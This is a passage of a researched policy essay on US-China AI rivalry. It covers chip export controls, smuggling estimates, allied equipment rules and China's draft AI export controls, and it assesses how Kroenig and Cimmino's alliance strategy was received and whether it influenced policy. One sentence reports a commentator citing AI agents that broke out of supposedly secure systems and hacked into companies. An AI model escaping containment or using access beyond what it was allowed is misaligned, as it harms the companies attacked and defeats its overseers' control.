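The companies' chip production is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory for its AI chips as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, for an overall lead of roughly 200 to 1. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 to 1, but Nvidia should get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, leaving it about 100 to 1 ahead. This fast memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

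Even so, the size of this gap does not show how much the controls achieved, because China was already behind in chips before they began. Money also matters, and Chan notes that Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But Williams (2025) reports in *Winning the Defining Contest* that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, and other Chinese start-ups may well be short of money.

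Chip factories provide the clearest evidence that the restrictions have affected China. Chan explains that without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers have to print the finest circuits in several passes with older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. They would have little reason to do this if they could buy EUV machines.

Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months, so the controls have held back China's computing power much more than its best models. Chan attributes this to more efficient software, smuggling, computing power rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A chip shortage may matter more when companies try to serve many users or run many AI agents at once.

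### Substitution and smuggling

The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but domestic chips took 41 percent in 2025, according to figures Chan cites. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new models.

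Market share can overstate Chinese chipmakers' progress, because their share of the domestic market rises when the United States keeps Nvidia's chips out, even if Chinese factories make no more than before. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its AI chips that year. The 2026 plans would be a large increase over that figure, if the companies achieved them.

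China also wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan believes that the American controls made this effort much more urgent and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. This is plausible because a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. But the long-term effect is a forecast, and the market figures cannot show how quickly China would have moved without the controls.

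Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the figure much higher, with restricted Nvidia chips in China drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, nearly nine times as much as the Horinger site (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Even the lower estimates mean that China has more computing power than its factories and legal imports provide, and that part of its progress under the controls came from smuggled chips.

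### The allies and chipmaking equipment

Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment months after the United States did, though neither government named China as the target. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, restricted exports of some of the company's older lithography machines.

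ASML's sales to China rose anyway, from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with the five leading equipment makers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The committee complained that differences between the allies' rules let foreign companies sell machines that American companies could not.

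The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up, which supports Kroenig and Cimmino's case for acting together. But three of the five equipment makers are American, so disagreement among allies cannot explain all the growth. Much of the equipment was for making ordinary chips used in cars and appliances, which the controls mostly did not cover. The totals show that the allies did not stop China from expanding its chip industry, but not how much of the equipment went into making AI chips.

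Washington has since tried both inducement and pressure. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes worldwide American controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools that exempt countries adopting equivalent rules. This comes close to the technology-control regime that Kroenig and Cimmino wanted, although each country still makes its own law. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American control to some equipment made abroad with American technology, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation mattered most.

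### China's own export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

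Kroenig and Cimmino wrote about keeping Western technology from leaking to China, but did not discuss what the allies should do if China withheld its own AI. Unlike the Chinese draft, the American rule issued a month later restricts remote access, because renting a chip gives a Chinese developer much the same computing power as owning one. China has a reason to leave remote access open, since its AI companies are trying to win users around the world, and a foreigner can use a model through a website without learning how to build it.

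## How the proposals were received

Few people outside the Atlantic Council responded to what Kroenig and Cimmino wrote about AI. A brief search found no independent review, scholarly article or official document that discusses those passages. Many people debated whether the United States should race China in AI, but the critics were mostly responding to governments and AI companies. Several of the strategy's measures became policy, though other institutes and officials had also proposed them.

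### Responses to Kroenig's papers

The most favorable assessment is the 2020 paper's own foreword, by Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "soft power." He calls the strategy logical, practical and comprehensive and encourages allied officials to study it. He considers partial decoupling necessary on security matters such as Huawei, but writes that total decoupling would be extremely costly, and impossible on shared problems such as climate change and infectious disease. Kroenig and Cimmino also reject total decoupling and want most trade to continue.

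Nye also rejects the comparison with the Cold War. The Soviet Union was a direct military and ideological threat, and Americans had almost no economic ties with it, whereas US trade with China came to half a trillion dollars. He sees little interest abroad in Chinese communism and thinks the danger comes from economic interdependence, because China is the leading trading partner of more countries than the United States is. Kroenig and Cimmino instead attribute the danger to China's political system, and describe its authoritarian capitalism as the first formidable alternative to open market democracy since the Cold War.

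The difference matters for technology policy. If the danger is dependence on China, a country needs other suppliers, and their form of government hardly matters. An alliance restricted to democracies makes more sense if the danger is autocracy. Nye doesn't pursue the point, and he never mentions AI in his foreword.

Publishers choose who writes a foreword and rarely print an unfavorable one, so a foreword is not an independent review. Neither is the *Foreign Policy* article in which Kroenig and Cimmino presented their plan. IMR, an Indian website, announced the paper by repeating Nye's description almost word for word and added no judgment. The Atlantic Council's *The Longer Telegram* (2021), another China strategy, lists the paper among related works, but the same center published both, and Kroenig's name is on the masthead.

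Chinese state media were more critical. On March 30, 2022, the *Global Times*, a nationalist Communist Party newspaper, attacked both the 2020 strategy and Kroenig's view that the United States must deal with Russia and China at the same time. The Atlantic Council's *Global Times cites Kroenig on strategic simultaneity* (2022) reports this in one paragraph, without repeating the newspaper's arguments. The Council filed it under defense policy, arms control and nuclear deterrence but not technology, so the dispute was probably about war.

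A month earlier, the China Daily editorial *US think tanks show Cold War bias* (2022) had called Kroenig a "Cold War monger" for urging Washington to prepare for war with both countries. It mentions neither AI nor the 2020 paper, but one of its complaints, that Americans sort countries into rivals and allies by ideology to claim the moral high ground, also applies to the paper.

MR Online, a socialist website, published a hostile commentary, adapted from the Chinese site Guancha, on the same war-planning article. It quotes Kroenig describing a new Cold War as dangerous as the last one, a comparison Nye had rejected in the foreword. It also reports that Kroenig cited the allies' combined share of world GDP to argue that they could afford to deter two enemies at once. In 2020, that share had supported the case for the allies to develop technology together.

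### Is there one AI race?

Colin Kahl, a Stanford scholar who was the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the competition has no single finish line. He is criticizing the 2025 action plan in which the Trump administration promised overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country dominates AI. He does not address Kroenig in this argument, but Kroenig and Cimmino had promised the leader much the same rewards, so the criticism also applies to them.

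Kahl divides the competition into several parts: building the most advanced models, controlling chips and data centers, influencing which technologies and standards other countries use, and putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in another. By his figures, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Yet he says the best Chinese models are already almost as good as the best American ones for routine work such as translation or customer service. The United States could therefore still have the most capable models while China spreads cheaper ones around the world and makes better use of AI in industry.

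This argument has several versions, none of them a reply to Kroenig. In July 2025, Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organizations and another to bring it into the economy. A 2026 Brookings article on China's multiple AI races gave a similar picture. In a Brookings podcast that June, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discussed why the two countries had chosen different approaches.

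Kroenig and Cimmino give part of an answer by judging the contest field by field, but they don't explain how to combine those judgments into an overall one. If China made the best robots and the United States the best language models, a reader couldn't tell from their paper who was ahead.

They could have argued that the races are connected, since computing power, for example, helps a country in nearly all of them. Advanced AI might also speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months became a lasting one, which would be the finish line that Kahl says is missing. The 2020 paper makes no such argument. Such an argument would also have made the dangers of racing much harder to ignore.

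Officials can accept Kahl's criticism of the idea of a single race and still restrict chip exports to keep one important advantage during a long competition. Kahl himself warns that selling Nvidia's H200 to China could help Chinese companies spread their technology abroad and build AI into machines and infrastructure. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further than Kahl and argue that the contest is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

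### Objections to a bloc of democracies

A group of democracies leaves out countries whose help it needs and may push them toward China. Jain and Kroenig replied that the world is already divided. In the 2020 paper, Kroenig and Cimmino are more conciliatory. They say that nobody should force a country to choose between the United States and China, and that other countries can work with Beijing wherever its conduct meets international standards. They also warn that leaders must use democratic values "carefully," because pushing them too far could alienate friendly autocracies and end cooperation with China. They hope to recruit partners such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and they want to give more authority to the G20, which includes China.

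Sparing other countries a choice between the United States and China works better for diplomacy than for AI chips. A government can attend both a democratic summit and a Chinese one. But a data center operator in Southeast Asia that wants American chips may have to turn away Chinese customers under the November 2026 rule, which in effect means choosing between the two countries. Kroenig and Cimmino want to ban Chinese involvement in AI and also spare other countries that choice, but they don't explain how to do both when American and Chinese companies want to use the same data center.

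According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, the American chip controls drew Japan and the Netherlands, both close US allies, into the technology competition against their will. Both still resist parts of the controls, such as limits on what individuals may do and how customers may use the products. The article criticizes US policy, not Kroenig's proposed alliance. Under an alliance like his, the Japanese and the Dutch might have had more say in the rules, although his second paper would have given the Dutch no permanent seat.

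Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. This shows that countries outside the democratic core have an alternative to working with the United States, but not that American policy pushed them toward China. Many governments would accept Chinese AI anyway because it is cheap, and they may sign agreements with Washington too.

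The Atlantic Council has warned that rivals will fill the vacuum if Americans do not equip their allies with AI, according to a 2026 column about the findings of its AI commission. Equipping allies is compatible with Kroenig's approach to the competition for partners, but the recommendation focuses more on what members gain from the alliance than on who belongs to it.

### Racing and caution

Critics had warned about the effect of racing on safety well before the 2020 paper. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger was countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI systems because they believed they were in a race, not that one of them would fall behind. Each side would endanger itself as well as its opponent. Scharre dismissed fears of a robot uprising, and his argument assumes only that software is unreliable and that a general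 or an executive feels there is no time to test it.

Kroenig and Cimmino do not answer this objection directly, although they refer in passing to a "new-tech arms race." They acknowledge that citizens have legitimate worries about trusting machines with their safety, but they count China's looser safety rules as an advantage in driverless cars. If a rival gains by accepting more accidents, a country that wants to stay ahead has a reason to accept more too. The talks with China that they recommend could remove this pressure only if both sides agreed to slow down and each could check that the other had.

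Arbel and Tokson connect the race to American deregulation. They note that President Trump rescinded an order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and that his later action plan, subtitled "Winning the Race," called for removing barriers to innovation. This sequence does not prove that fear of China caused the deregulation, which many companies wanted for their own reasons. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that China has adopted AI laws more aggressively than the United States, including requirements for public chatbots. This weakens the claim that any American rule gives an advantage to an unregulated competitor, though some of China's rules serve censorship more than safety.

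Before the Trump-Xi summit, Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, called for the United States and China to make safety a shared priority instead of racing for dominance. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026), he cited AI agents that had broken out of supposedly secure systems and hacked into companies by September 2026. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, and he was criticizing American politicians and technology executives rather than Kroenig.

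The Atlantic Council's leadership was also becoming more worried. The column that urged Trump and Xi to rethink the AI race appeared in Inflection Points, which the organization's president, Frederick Kempe, writes every week, so he is almost certainly its author. Kempe had also been an executive editor of the 2020 strategy, which makes his view more interesting than an outside critic's.

His emphasis had changed since his earlier columns. In November, in *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Kempe (2025) wrote that the world had entered its most consequential technology race since the dawn of the nuclear age. He already doubted that the prize was a single superweapon, and expected the race to determine how societies think, work and make decisions. In a later column, he complained that markets were rewarding speed and scale but not international coordination,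 and that existing institutions had no means of managing AI. The September headline still presupposes a race, but one that the two leaders should run differently. Kempe put the danger of the most advanced AI at the top of the agenda, which Kroenig and Cimmino had not done, but he was not disowning the 2020 strategy, which had also recommended talks.

### Did the papers influence policy?

American policy came to resemble the strategy on subsidies, export controls and talks with Beijing. Evidence that Kroenig's papers contributed to this could include official documents that cite them, testimony in which officials credit them, or staff who worked on them and then moved into the relevant jobs. It could also include a government adopting an unusual idea soon after Kroenig proposed it.

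No such document or testimony has turned up for the AI proposals. The timing is not evidence of influence either, because both the idea of an AI race and the alternative of mixing competition with cooperation were already common a year before Kroenig and Cimmino published. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In November 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, sent legislators an interim report that raised serious concerns about China's strengths. A month later, Pascal and Hwang (2019) criticized the "arms race" label and recommended a mix of competition and cooperation.

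The proposal most clearly linked to the 2022 export controls came from Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In December 2019 he proposed that the United States and its allies control exports of chipmaking equipment to preserve their lead in AI chips. Khan later worked on technology at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. Tarun Chhabra, who had been at the same center and at Brookings, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology under Biden. The congressional commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended working with Japan and the Netherlands to deny China advanced lithography machines. Khan's later jobs don't prove that his paper caused the controls, but they connect his proposal to the offices responsible, and nothing similar connects Kroenig's papers to the controls.

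Kroenig's access to policymakers is easiest to document on nuclear weapons, his specialty. He served on the congressional commission on nuclear strategy that reported in 2023 and recommended preparing to deter Russia and China simultaneously, as he had argued the year before.

Later strategies that resemble his are also weak evidence of his influence. *Rising to the Challenge* (Hass, Jones and Allen, 2021) sought a China strategy that could keep both allied participation and American public support, as Kroenig and Cimmino had. *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (Raimondo, 2026) called for outcompeting China on the technology while working with it on the risks. Gina Raimondo was commerce secretary when the department imposed the 2022 controls, so her agreement would matter if it came from reading Kroenig. But she could have reached the same position from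 Pascal and Hwang, her own staff or her experience in the job.

Private influence is harder to rule out, because policy planning officials meet outside experts at the D-10 Strategy Forum and can pick up ideas there without recording the source. But what governments adopted does not suggest much influence. They took up subsidies and export controls, which many others were recommending, and did not create the D-10 technology alliance, the proposal most closely associated with Kroenig. His Chinese critics also treated him as typical, with China Daily describing his call to prepare for two wars as the general view of the major American think tanks.
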